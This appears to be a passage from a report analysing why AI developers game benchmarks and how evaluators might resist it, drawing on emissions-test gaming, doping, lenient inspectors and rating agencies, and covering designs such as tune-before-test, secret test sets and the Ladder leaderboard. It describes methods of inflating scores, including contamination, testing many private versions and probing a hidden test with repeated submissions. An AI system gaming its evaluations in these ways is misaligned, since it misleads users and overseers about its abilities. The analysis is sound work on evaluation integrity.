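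Companies that manipulate their accounts at the same time could still be responding to competition. Until a fraud is exposed, other companies see only impressive profits and may inflate their own to match. But a stock market boom could also lead each company to cheat independently. The accounting evidence therefore supports independent cheating at least as well as it supports following rivals.

### Fuel figures at every carmaker

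In 2007 the European Union announced a limit on the average carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions of the cars each company sold, with enforcement beginning in 2012. Several countries also linked car taxes to emissions. The official figures came from a laboratory test in which a driver ran the car on rollers. The rules did not expressly stop carmakers from modifying the test car, so they taped over gaps in the bodywork, removed side mirrors and overinflated the tyres.

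Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared official fuel consumption figures with fuel purchases by about 266,000 drivers in the Netherlands. They define the gap as the extra fuel a car uses on the road, divided by its official consumption. A car with an official figure of 4 litres per 100 kilometres that uses 6 litres on the road has a gap of 50%. The average gap rose from about 12% for cars released in 1998 to almost 55% for those released in 2014. They estimate that about 65% of the apparent improvement since the new policies was false.

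Most of these drivers had company cars and may have driven differently from other people. That matters less for the trend, unless the difference changed over time. The rise remained when the researchers controlled for car model, fuel type, season and distance driven.

The gap grew at all ten of the brands with the most data, including Volkswagen, Toyota and Ford. Each carmaker had a reason to game the test whether or not its rivals did. When the EU announced the limit, no company met it, and the average fine would have been €1,250 per car if they had left their cars unchanged. Reynaert and Sallee note that the rules also set companies similar goals, which leaves researchers little variation to use. Because all the carmakers faced the same incentive at the same time, researchers can't tell from the data whether they followed one another or gamed the test independently.

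Their simulations suggest that the regulation roughly tripled a company's benefit from gaming the test when every other company was honest. A carmaker, like a developer in the contamination game, would therefore have been strongly tempted to cheat even if no rival did.

Buyers benefited in most of the simulations, even when the false figures fooled them. Gaming spared carmakers the cost of real compliance, and they passed some of the savings on in lower prices. Society still lost the promised cut in emissions. When there is no regulation to evade, gaming raises prices in the model, because buyers pay for quality they don't get. AI benchmarks are mostly closer to that second case.

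#### A better test and a new gap

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has tracked the gap for years. In 2017, Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high* reported the ICCT's estimate that the average gap had reached 42%, more than four times its 2001 level. Its growth was also showing the first signs of slowing.

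The EU introduced a more realistic laboratory test that year and later required new cars to carry meters that record their fuel use. CarExpert's *The green tech that's more than three times dirtier* reports that, in the first meter data, petrol cars emitted 23.7% more CO₂ than their official figures and diesel cars 18.1% more. The gap was about half what it had been under the old test.

Cars' CO2 emissions fell much less on the road than in official tests. ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2024) converts the newer official figures to the scale of the old test. Between 2009 and 2022, official emissions from new petrol, diesel and conventional hybrid cars fell by 19.5%, while their on-road emissions fell by 5.8%. The ICCT also found that the gap was growing again under the new test. The carmakers' association ACEA disputed this, according to Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher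 than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*. ACEA argued that the ICCT's road data were unrepresentative and that the official meters had not been in use long enough to show a trend.

The ICCT has since used meter data from about 8 million cars. The largest gap is now in plug-in hybrids, which can run on electricity or fuel. EVMagz reports that their emissions on the road in 2023 were on average 400% above the official figures, up from 265% in 2021. The ICCT blames this largely on an official formula that overestimates how often people drive on electricity. A carmaker can benefit from such a formula without tampering with a test or copying anyone.

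Regulators adjusted the formula in 2025 and planned another correction for 2027. But a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections, according to newmobility.news' *ICCT* (2026). Companies that benefit from a measure have a reason to resist correcting it, even when everyone knows it is too generous.

### What Volkswagen's exposure showed

The Volkswagen scandal of September 2015 mainly concerned nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe, rather than CO₂. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected the laboratory test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

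Governments then tested other companies' cars. In 2016, Britain's Department for Transport reported on 37 popular diesel models and found no comparable software outside the Volkswagen group. Yet the newest models emitted an average of about six times the laboratory limit when driven on a track or road. Many companies had designed pollution controls that worked well under test conditions but poorly in ordinary weather or traffic.

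Volkswagen's software was therefore an extreme version of a common practice. Volkswagen had kept the software secret, and there is little sign that other carmakers were copying it. They faced the same weak test and had the same reasons to save money on pollution controls. American authorities later accused Fiat Chrysler and Daimler of using illegal software too. Both companies paid large civil settlements without admitting wrongdoing, but Fiat Chrysler's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to criminal conspiracy in 2022. Volkswagen was not alone, but these cases don't show that its conduct influenced the others.

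In 2021 the European Commission found that three German carmakers, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, had agreed not to compete by cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. It did not accuse them of agreeing to cheat on the emissions test. The problem in this case was too little competition, because a company that made cleaner cars could have embarrassed the others.

From September 2017, new car models in the EU also had to pass a nitrogen oxide test on the road, with portable measuring equipment. Later diesel cars emitted much less than those approved in the laboratory alone. The rule applied to every manufacturer, so none had to trust the others to improve first. Fuel use had no equivalent limit, although CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) reported that the ICCT's Peter Mock had called for one.

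### The doping game

In 1987, Gunnar Breivik, a Norwegian philosopher of sport, described doping as a prisoner's dilemma. The economists Aleksander Berentsen (2002) and Kjetil Haugen (2004) later built mathematical versions. In the simplest version, two equally good athletes compete for a prize, and a drug guarantees victory over a clean opponent.

Suppose the prize is worth 10 units. An athlete who dopes has a 10% chance of getting caught and losing 20 units to a ban, so the expected loss is 2 units. The first two rows of the table show one athlete's average payoff.

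The last two rows show a different game. Most professional cyclists help a team leader rather than try to win the race themselves, and they need to keep up with the group to keep their jobs. Suppose a contract is worth 10 units to such a rider and his next best job is worth 3. He can keep up without drugs if the others are clean, but not if they dope.

| | Rivals are clean | Rivals dope |
|---|---|---|
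| **Racing for a prize, clean** | 5 | 0 |
| **Racing for a prize, doped** | 8 | 3 |
| **Racing to keep a job, clean** | 10 | 3 |
| **Racing to keep a job, doped** | 8 | 8 |

Whatever the rival does, an athlete racing for the prize gains 3 units by doping. So both athletes dope and get 3 units each, although they would get 5 each if both stayed clean. With the same ban, the chance of detection would have to exceed 25% to deter them.

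The helper loses 2 units by doping if the other riders are clean, so he has no reason to start. He gains 5 units by doping if they are doped, because the whole race is faster and he has to keep up or find another job. Leaders who dope to win can therefore push helpers to dope just to stay in the sport.

### Cycling before and after the blood passport

In the 1990s many cyclists began using erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that helps the body carry oxygen by increasing red blood cells. Sports authorities had no direct test for it until 2000. In its 2012 decision against Lance Armstrong, the US Anti-Doping Agency said it could link 20 of the 21 top-three finishers in the Tour de France between 1999 and 2005 to likely doping through confessions, bans, public investigations or blood tests above the sport's limit.

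The number shows how common doping was, but the riders' accounts are better evidence of why. Jonathan Vaughters, a former teammate of Armstrong's, wrote in *The New York Times* in 2012 that refusing to dope had meant giving up the dream of competing. Other riders described much the same choice. These accounts fit the helper's game well. Like Huawei's executive, the riders had a reason to excuse themselves, but many gave evidence that also damaged their own reputations.

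Some riders stayed clean and suffered for it. Christophe Bassons, a French rider who spoke publicly against doping, left the 1999 Tour de France after other riders turned on him. Teams could also organise doping, so a rider might face pressure from his employer as well as his rivals. AI companies have no exact equivalent, but a manager who demands a higher score might put similar pressure on staff.

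In 2008 the International Cycling Union introduced the biological passport, which tracks each rider's blood values over time and looks for unusual changes instead of a particular drug. Extreme blood values became much rarer, which suggests that the heaviest doping declined. If so, clean helpers would have found it easier to keep up and had less reason to follow others into doping.

But milder blood values don't prove that riders stopped doping. In a 2011 experiment led by Michael Ashenden, ten volunteers took small, frequent doses of EPO, and the passport's software flagged none of them. An independent commission on cycling reported in 2015 that one respected professional thought 90% of riders were still doping, while another said 20%. With estimates this far apart, nobody can say how many riders stopped.

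Racing speeds don't settle the question either. In 2024 Tadej Pogačar climbed to Plateau de Beille, in the Pyrenees, more than three minutes faster than Marco Pantani had in 1998, at the height of the EPO era. Better bicycles, nutrition and tactics could explain much of the difference, and a fast time isn't evidence that a particular rider doped. Heavy doping probably did fall after 2008, but riders may also have responded to the passport by taking smaller doses.

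### What would make AI a similar case?

EPO makes a cyclist faster, so a clean rival loses the race itself. Gaming a benchmark improves only a developer's score, and customers who try both models may still prefer the honest developer's. In this respect, false accounts and fuel figures are closer to AI than doping is. Cycling becomes a good comparison if a developer needs a high score to get a trial, perhaps because investors or large customers shortlist developers from a ranking. A start-up in that position resembles the helper who needs to keep up, while a rich company chasing first place is more like an athlete racing for the prize.

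How honest competitors respond also depends on whether they suspect the cheat. Sprint's managers believed WorldCom's figures and looked for faults in their own company, while cyclists usually had a good idea of what their rivals were taking. AI developers are probably somewhere in between, since they can test a rival's public model on new questions but can't see its training data. A developer that believed a rival's inflated score might respond with more research or lower prices, which would be costly but wouldn't be gaming.

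If a new benchmark suddenly becomes important to customers, developers may all start gaming it at the same time, without any of them following another, as carmakers did with the fuel test under the European rules. AI benchmarks would match the cycling case only if at least some developers would stay honest among honest rivals, and start gaming only when staying honest lost them customers or funding.

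## Do the evaluators lower their standards too?

AI developers choose which benchmark results to publish, and evaluators may depend on developers for money, early access to models or publicity. A strict evaluator may therefore lose developers' support to a more lenient one. If evaluators relax their standards to avoid this, their competition to give high scores becomes a second race alongside the one among developers to get them.

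Garages that test car exhausts have competed by lowering their standards, and credit rating agencies may have done the same. AI evaluators have similar motives, but there is little evidence that they have inflated scores.

### Garages that pass dirty cars

In New York State, private garages check whether cars meet emissions limits. The state fixes the fee at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract drivers by passing cars that should fail. A garage that does this may keep those drivers' repair business, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year.

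*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. The pass rate was 93%, and each additional garage within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) raised it by 0.07 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, that is equivalent to about one in every hundred failing cars passing instead.

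The effect was slightly larger, at 0.09 points, when the researchers allowed for each car's model, age, mileage and location, which suggests that it wasn't due to cars being cleaner in places with many garages. It was absent at garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so have no customers to lose.

The clearest sign of cheating is that the cars that benefited from competition were the older ones, which were easier to cheat on. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the records in a car's computer just before the test, but this also resets some of the computer's self-checks. The rules allowed two incomplete self-checks on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and only one on later cars, so erasing the records worked better on the older cars.

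| Group | Rise in pass rate for each additional garage nearby (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| **Cars from 1996–2000** | 0.25 |
| **Cars from 2001 or later** | about 0 |
| **Established garages** | 0.07 |
| **Garages in their first year** | 0.29 |

Bennett and colleagues conclude that new garages lead the decline in standards, which seems to be true only in crowded areas. With no rivals nearby, a new garage's pass rate was almost 1 percentage point lower than an established one's. By these estimates, new garages became more lenient than established ones only when they had more than four rivals nearby, and the average garage had 1.6.

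A study from Chile suggests why the effect in New York was so small. The Chilean government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each local market. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) uses more than 15 million inspections of older cars to study what happened when the government let more firms into 13 of these markets. Existing firms' pass rate on emissions tests rose from 90% to about 95%, so they rejected about half as many cars. Pollution monitors in markets with a new competitor recorded about 20% more air pollution.

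The effect was strongest where a monopoly ended, and further competitors added little. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, where several firms already compete, they found almost no effect. New York's garages had probably long been lenient, so one more rival made little difference.

The Chilean study is better evidence of competitive pressure than the carmakers' fuel figures, because competition increased at different times in different places. However, pass rates began to rise at least six months before a new firm opened, so the existing firms weren't copying it. They apparently wanted a reputation for easy passes before drivers could go elsewhere.

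In Barahona and colleagues' model of a market with two firms that test cars, each firm gains more from leniency when its rival is lenient, so either both are honest or both are lenient. Both would be better off honest, because they share the same number of cars either way and leniency puts their licences at risk. Real firms still failed to stay honest, so the researchers recommend giving each market to a single firm.

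### Shopping for a credit rating

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Borrowers usually pay for their own ratings, and they can get opinions from several agencies and publish only the most favourable. Economists call this rating shopping.

A borrower who gets ratings from several agencies and publishes only the best one can mislead investors even if every agency is honest, just as an AI developer can inflate a model's score by disclosing results selectively. If each agency has a 20% chance of mistakenly giving a risky bond a good rating, and their mistakes are independent, a borrower who asks three agencies has a 49% chance of getting at least one good rating.

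Shopping also gives agencies a reason to lower their standards. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro model this in *The Credit Ratings Game*. An agency wants to sell its rating, but its reputation suffers if investors catch it understating the risk. Suppose a sale brings in 1 unit, and a default on an overrated bond would cost the agency 10 units of future business. If the bond has a 15% chance of default, a generous rating costs the agency 1.5 units on average, which is more than it earns from the sale. In a boom, when the chance might be only 5%, the average cost falls to 0.5 units and inflating the rating becomes profitable. A new competitor could have a similar effect by reducing the future business the agency stands to lose.

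In the model, ratings are also more inflated when more investors take them at face value. By the same reasoning, an AI evaluator would be most tempted to be lenient when many of its readers are new to the subject.

The evidence on whether competition has lowered credit rating standards is mixed. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the industry, until a third agency, Fitch, became a serious competitor. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as competition from Fitch increased, the two older agencies' ratings rose, matched market yields less closely, and became worse at predicting default. Higher ratings could have meant that borrowers were safer, but the loss of accuracy suggests that standards had slipped.

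However, Fitch may have grown most in industries where ratings were changing for other reasons. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) allowed for this and found no evidence that competition had inflated ratings. The evidence that competition lowers standards is therefore weaker for rating agencies than for garages.

### An experiment with auditors

The best evidence on how to make evaluators more honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories must hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. On average, factories paid about 24,000 rupees, although a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors presumably saved money by skipping some measurements.

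Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform together with the state regulator. The two-year experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have such an audit. Half of them, chosen at random, entered a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
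- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audits reported a reading as within the legal limit when the repeat measurement was above it. The reform cut such false reports by about 80%. Plants in the new system then reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest plants reduced it most.

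Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement seems to come from better incentives rather than a better choice of auditors. The researchers introduced the changes together and couldn't tell how much each one contributed. They also didn't vary the number of competing auditors, so the experiment is evidence about who should choose, pay and check an evaluator, not about the effects of competition.

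### Who pays AI evaluators?

Unlike a garage or a Gujarati auditor, an AI evaluator can test any publicly available model without the developer's permission. In Wang and Xu's (2015) model of credit ratings, competition makes ratings inflation worse if agencies publish only the ratings that borrowers pay for, but reduces it if they can also publish ratings that nobody asked for. But AI evaluators often want things that only developers can provide, such as unreleased models and large contracts.

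#### Arena

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its founders turned it into a company in 2025 and raised $100 million that May from investors led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office. In September 2025 the company began selling evaluations to businesses, including AI developers. Investors valued it at $1.7 billion in January 2026. Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in developers that Arena ranks, such as Mistral and xAI.

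Arena therefore has a motive to please the companies it ranks, but this doesn't show that it has raised any company's ranking. Its scores come from visitors' votes, so any leniency would more likely appear in its rules or in the access it gives developers. The closest example is the private testing that benefited large developers, but Arena allowed this before it had evaluations to sell. A wish to offer visitors the newest models could explain that decision as well as a financial motive could. And when Meta misled readers with its special version of Llama 4, Arena published the evidence, which embarrassed a company whose models it needed.

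#### FrontierMath

OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems in FrontierMath, the mathematics test it used to advertise o3. In January 2025, after the arrangement drew criticism, Epoch AI explained that OpenAI owned these problems and could see the questions and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 problems for which it would get only the questions. Epoch AI also admitted that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had deserved to know who might see their work.

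In the talk *The Benchmarks Game*, Emrani (2025), who heads a company that sells evaluation tools, objects that OpenAI could study Epoch AI's benchmark questions, test its own model and announce a score before anyone else could check it. OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for o3. Withholding 50 solutions would help Epoch AI detect memorised answers, but OpenAI could still use the questions to decide what kinds of problems to train its models on.

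Epoch AI lowered its standards of disclosure by keeping the arrangement secret, but there is no sign that it lowered its scoring standards. In April 2025 it tested the public release of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, lower than OpenAI's own result. The two results aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model and probably gave it more computing time, and the set of problems had changed. Still, an evaluator that wanted to flatter its funder would have had good reason not to publish the lower score.

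#### Companies that sell training data

Scale AI sells training data to developers and also ranks their models on private tests. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) points out that Scale AI's customers have included OpenAI and Cohere, whose models it evaluates. Meta owns 49% of the company and also has models to promote.

Bansal and Maini argue that such a company could favour its customers without meaning to. If the same experts write training answers and judge the tests, they may prefer models that have learned their style. To simulate this, Bansal and Maini used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of two companies' experts. They trained one copy of a Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers to 10,000 instructions and another on Claude's. GPT-4o and Claude then judged both copies on 805 new questions.

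| Judge | Wins for the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Wins for the copy trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 51% | 49% |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 39% | 61% |

On a rating scale like Arena's, GPT-4o's student model came out 7 points ahead when GPT-4o was the judge and 81 points behind when Claude was. Human experts might have less consistent tastes than an AI model, so the bias could be smaller in practice. Bansal and Maini say they don't see this effect in Scale AI's actual rankings. The experiment shows how favouritism could arise, and Scale AI's contracts show why it might, but neither is evidence that it has happened.

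### Good tests cost more than they earn

Evaluators can also let standards fall by spending too little on their tests. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue that such underspending is likely, because a good public benchmark helps many people who don't pay for it, including customers, researchers and regulators.

The cost of writing tests also keeps rising. A question separates the best models only if it is close to the limit of what they can do. As models improve, evaluators therefore need harder questions, which fewer people can write. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, thinks it is much clearer how to raise scores than how to build meaningful tests for the most advanced models.

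An evaluator that receives only part of a benchmark's benefits could spend far too little on it. Suppose that spending I on a benchmark produces benefits worth 20√I to society. The best amount to spend is 100, because beyond that point another unit of spending adds less than one unit of benefit. An evaluator that receives only a quarter of the benefits would stop at 6.25, and society would get benefits worth 50 instead of 200.

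Nobody has measured what share evaluators receive. Esposito and Zhang's evidence concerns the cost of experts and comes from records of more than 1,000 professionals who did AI training and evaluation work through the company micro1. The premium they earned over their usual pay was 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. This supports the claim that hard questions are expensive, but it doesn't prove that evaluators spend too little on them. And micro1, which supplies such experts, would benefit if evaluators spent more.

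A developer can provide the missing funding, as OpenAI did for FrontierMath. Esposito and Zhang warn that developers have an incentive to steer a test towards what their own models do well. A funder could do this by influencing which subjects the test covers, without changing any scores. Outsiders would struggle to tell this influence from an honest judgement about which subjects matter. Esposito and Zhang therefore want governments to fund evaluation institutes independent of developers.

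### Can evaluators afford to lose their credibility?

The usual reply to these worries is that evaluators depend on their credibility. If readers stopped believing Arena's rankings, developers would have no reason to care about them, and Arena would have little to sell.

This works only if the people who value accuracy have some control over the evaluator's income. New York's garages face no such pressure. Drivers want a pass and can get one from any licensed garage, so a garage known for strictness would lose customers. The state made nearly 7,000 inspections of garages in 2010 and took away 66 licences, but this evidently didn't deter the rest from cheating.

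Gujarat is a more interesting test because the regulator claimed to know which auditors were good. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the reports of 17 audit firms under the old system with independent measurements. Fifteen firms underreported pollution on average, although the difference was statistically significant for only seven. The worst understated pollution by 1.5 standard deviations, while a few were accurate.

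The accurate firms survived and may even have earned more. A firm at the 75th percentile of accuracy charged about 12% more than one at the 25th, though with so few firms this could be chance. Its clients also received 22% fewer costly penalties. The researchers suggest that cleaner factories hired honest auditors to prove to the regulator that they were clean. Credibility was therefore valuable to only some customers, and it didn't keep most of the market honest.

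A developer with a really good model, like a clean factory, gains from strict testing, because a high score on a lenient test proves little. Strict AI evaluators could survive by serving such developers, while others continued to publish results from easier tests.

Futuremark's retreat in its dispute with Nvidia is the clearest case of a benchmark company giving way. Even in that case, Futuremark later banned Nvidia's methods, perhaps out of concern for its reputation.

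Arena and Epoch AI, by contrast, published results that embarrassed powerful developers. Both were under public scrutiny at the time, so these cases are weaker evidence of how they would treat a developer without it.

An evaluator that dominates its field might find it easier to be strict, as the Chilean monopolies did. In *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025) found that influence over AI benchmarks is highly concentrated, at 0.89 on a scale from 0 (all institutions have equal influence) to 1 (one institution has all of it). They measured influence mainly by academic citations and left out benchmarks that keep their data secret, so the figure is little guide to the influence of companies such as Scale AI. An AI developer can also usually leave a bad score out of its announcement, whereas a driver in a Chilean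 town with one inspection firm has to accept its verdict.

### Conditions for independence

Some evaluators have proposed rules for themselves. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Evaluator Forum has set out minimum conditions for independent evaluation, covering access to models, pay that depends on the result, and recusal for conflicts of interest. Guaranteed access would make it harder for a developer to punish a strict evaluator by withholding its next model. Limits on pay that depends on the result would remove the most direct reward for giving a high score.

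The Gujarat experiment suggests that such rules may not be enough. Under the state's old system, an audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report. Auditors still had reason to please their clients, because a dissatisfied plant could hire someone else.

The reform that worked in Gujarat stopped plants from choosing their own auditors. In an AI version, developers would pay into a common fund, which an independent body would use to assign evaluators and repeat some of their tests. Laws that require outside audits of AI developers could recreate Gujarat's original problem if they let each developer choose and pay its own auditor.

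## Can a benchmark be designed so that gaming does not pay?

Even an evaluator that is independent of developers can run a test that is easy to game. It can't control how much customers and investors value first place, but it can reduce how much a developer gains by preparing for the test. Several designs do this, though none works against every kind of gaming.

### Giving every model the same practice

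With tune-before-test, the evaluator trains every model on the same task data before scoring it. Chen and colleagues add this step to their ranking game, in which competition between developers has no stable outcome if a higher rank is worth more than the effort of overtaking a rival. The evaluator first announces how much training it will give every model, and developers then decide whether to add more of their own.

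The common training makes overtaking harder because practice has diminishing returns. Suppose every 100 steps of training halve the distance between a model's score and its ceiling. The ceiling is 82 for developer A's model and 80 for developer B's, and each model starts 20 points below its own ceiling.

| Common training (steps) | A's score | B's score | Extra steps B needs to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
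| 0 | 62 | 60 | 15 |
| 200 | 77 | 75 | 74 |
| 300 | 79.5 | 77.5 | 232 |
| 400 | 80.75 | 78.75 | impossible |

A's lead is always 2 points, but B needs more and more practice to close it as the common training gets longer. Practice that B did in advance also loses most of its value. Without common training, 15 steps of practice would have brought B level with A, but after 400 steps of common training they add only about 0.1 points.

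In Chen and colleagues' Winogrande experiment with Qwen2.5 models, the number of extra steps needed to change the ranking rose from 18 to 384,668 after 3,000 steps of common training. The larger number is extrapolated from fitted curves and is more than 100 times the 3,000 steps they cover. A small error in the curves' shape could change it enormously, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

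A little common training may be enough. In another calculation from the same curves, if a developer would do up to 1,000 steps of training to move up one place, about four steps of common training would remove the incentive to overtake, even for the two models that are hardest to keep apart.

The choice of training data is a bigger problem. Many reasoning tests have no official training set, and the one for the general knowledge test MMLU is largely reading comprehension. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained the same small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on the dataset. An evaluator's choice of data could therefore favour some models, even by accident.

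Wang and Heckel propose a version that needs only one example with a known answer. The model first practises on that example to learn the format. It then attempts each of the benchmark's questions many times, and the training rewards answers that match its most common one. On MATH500, the choice of example changed the result by less than 1 point. The risk of contamination from training on the test's questions seems limited, because the model never sees the answers and models scored almost as well on questions held back from this training.

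In published results, models that other researchers had built by further training Qwen2.5-Math-7B led the original by 27 points on average. After all the models had the same practice, that lead almost vanished. A model trained on the output of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage, so the method doesn't make all models look equal.

Both versions require the evaluator to train each model. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, but a closed model can be trained only if its developer provides a way. Common training also can't remove test answers that a model has memorised, so it works better against training on the test task than against contamination. Most customers use a model without training it further, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that tuning blurs the difference between what a model can already do and how well it adapts.

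### Keeping developers guessing

An evaluator can instead hide what it will test. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models an evaluator that wants AI systems to be good at every task people need but knows only some of those tasks. The paper proves that a fixed, published test can't guarantee this, because a developer that cares only about its score puts no effort into abilities the test doesn't cover.

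Suppose a developer has 12 units of effort to divide between mathematics, coding and translation, which matter equally to users. Its score in each is 30 times the square root of the effort it spends there. If the evaluator announces that it will test only mathematics and coding, the developer ignores translation. If the evaluator will draw one task at random from a secret list, and the developer thinks all three abilities are equally likely to come up, its best choice is to divide its effort equally among them.

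| | Mathematics | Coding | Translation | Average for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Published test of two abilities** | 73 | 73 | 0 | 49 |
| **Secret test** | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The secret list doesn't have to include translation, as long as the developer believes that it might. An evaluator can therefore encourage abilities that it doesn't know how to test if developers overestimate how much it knows. If the developer guesses that the list contains only mathematics and coding, the advantage disappears. Truong and colleagues show that the maximum loss to users depends on how far the developer's beliefs about the test differ from what users need.

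Their model has only one developer, so it leaves out competition for rank, which could change the result. Suppose the secret list does include all three abilities, one developer has divided its effort equally, and a second has ignored translation. If the evaluator tests one randomly chosen ability and rewards only first place, the second developer wins two times out of three. The evaluator can prevent this by testing all three abilities and averaging the scores, since the first developer then wins by 60 to 49. But testing more tasks also reveals more of the list.

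#### How a secret test leaks

If the evaluator reveals the tasks after each round, developers gradually learn what it tends to ask. Truong and colleagues calculate an upper limit on how much users can lose as a result. As a share of its maximum, the limit is

m/(m + F)

where F is the number of possible tasks and m is the number of past tasks that are still a useful guide. If the evaluator never changes what it tests, m keeps growing. If it replaces a tenth of its mix of tasks each round, only about the last ten rounds remain useful. The table assumes 400 possible tasks.

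| Tasks revealed per round | Share of the mix replaced per round | Limit after 5 rounds | Limit after 20 rounds | Limit in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | none | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| 5 | none | 6% | 20% | 100% |
| 20 | 10% | 20% | 33% | 33% |
| 20 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Using fewer tasks slows the leak but makes scores less reliable. If a model's scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, its average over 20 tasks has a standard error of about 4.5 points. With five tasks, the standard error doubles to about 9 points.

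Replacing tasks helps only if the new ones cover what the old ones missed. New questions of the same kind would stop developers from using memorised answers, but they could still specialise in such questions. A simulation of this used data from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and an evaluator that at first tested only four of eight skills. Users' losses kept growing when the evaluator never corrected its choice of tasks, but rose at first and then fell when it did.

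To make such corrections, an evaluator has to find out what it is missing, for example from audits or users' complaints. It also has to work fast. HELM, a large collection of benchmarks run by Stanford University, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers elsewhere produced hundreds each year.

#### The price of secrecy

Readers can't check a secret test for mistakes or favouritism. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues suggest that evaluators keep the questions private but publish what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. Their model is the SAT, the American college admissions test. The College Board keeps current questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

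Test questions are hard to keep secret from the developer of a closed model, because the evaluator usually has to send every question to the developer's computers, where the company could record it. A private test set therefore relies partly on the developer's honesty, unless each question is used only once or the model runs on the evaluator's own machines.

### Limiting what developers learn from their scores

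Repeated scores can reveal information about a hidden test's answers even if nobody sees them. A competitor could submit many sets of random guesses, keep those that happen to score above average, and combine them by majority vote. The combined guesses would score well on that test but no better than chance on a new one.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a leaderboard that resists this. It releases a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin. Suppose a competitor's best score is 80 and the margin is 1 point. Submissions that score 79.7, 80.4 and 80.9 are all reported as 80. One that scores 81.3 is reported as 81, because the Ladder also rounds its results. The competitor can't tell which of the small changes helped, so it can't combine the ones that raised its score by chance.

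With k submissions and n test questions, the error in the best published score grows no faster than

(log k / n)^(1/3)

apart from a constant and a minor term. Under the method then used by Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, the error could grow with the square root of k. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 would multiply it by 10, whereas the Ladder's limit would rise by only about 26%.

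Blum and Hardt also tested both methods in practice. Under a deliberate attack, Kaggle's scores quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder's stayed close to the truth. On entries from a real Kaggle competition, the two leaderboards did not differ significantly, but the competition had little overfitting for the Ladder to prevent. The evidence that the Ladder stops cheating therefore comes from the attack, while the real entries show that it does little harm to an honest competition.

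A competitor can get around the limit by using several accounts and collecting replies on each. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt offer a stricter version that compares each submission with the scores already on the leaderboard, whoever submitted them.

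The Ladder protects a hidden test from repeated guessing. It doesn't stop developers from training on the test task, and it can't protect a public benchmark, which developers can run as often as they like on their own computers.

#### Private versions on Arena

After finding that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Arena, Singh and colleagues recommended that the leaderboard publish the scores of all the versions a developer tests, disclose how many there were, and not allow scores to be withdrawn. They also wanted a strict public limit on how many private versions each developer can test before a launch. The limit should apply to the whole company, because outsiders can't check the type or size of a model that runs on the developer's computers.

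Limiting the number of versions a developer can test would reduce the advantage from luck but not remove it. With 3,000 votes for each version, cutting the number of identical versions from 27 to three would reduce how much luck inflates the best score, on average, from about 13 points to about 5. Publishing every score would help more, because readers could see how many versions the developer had tested.

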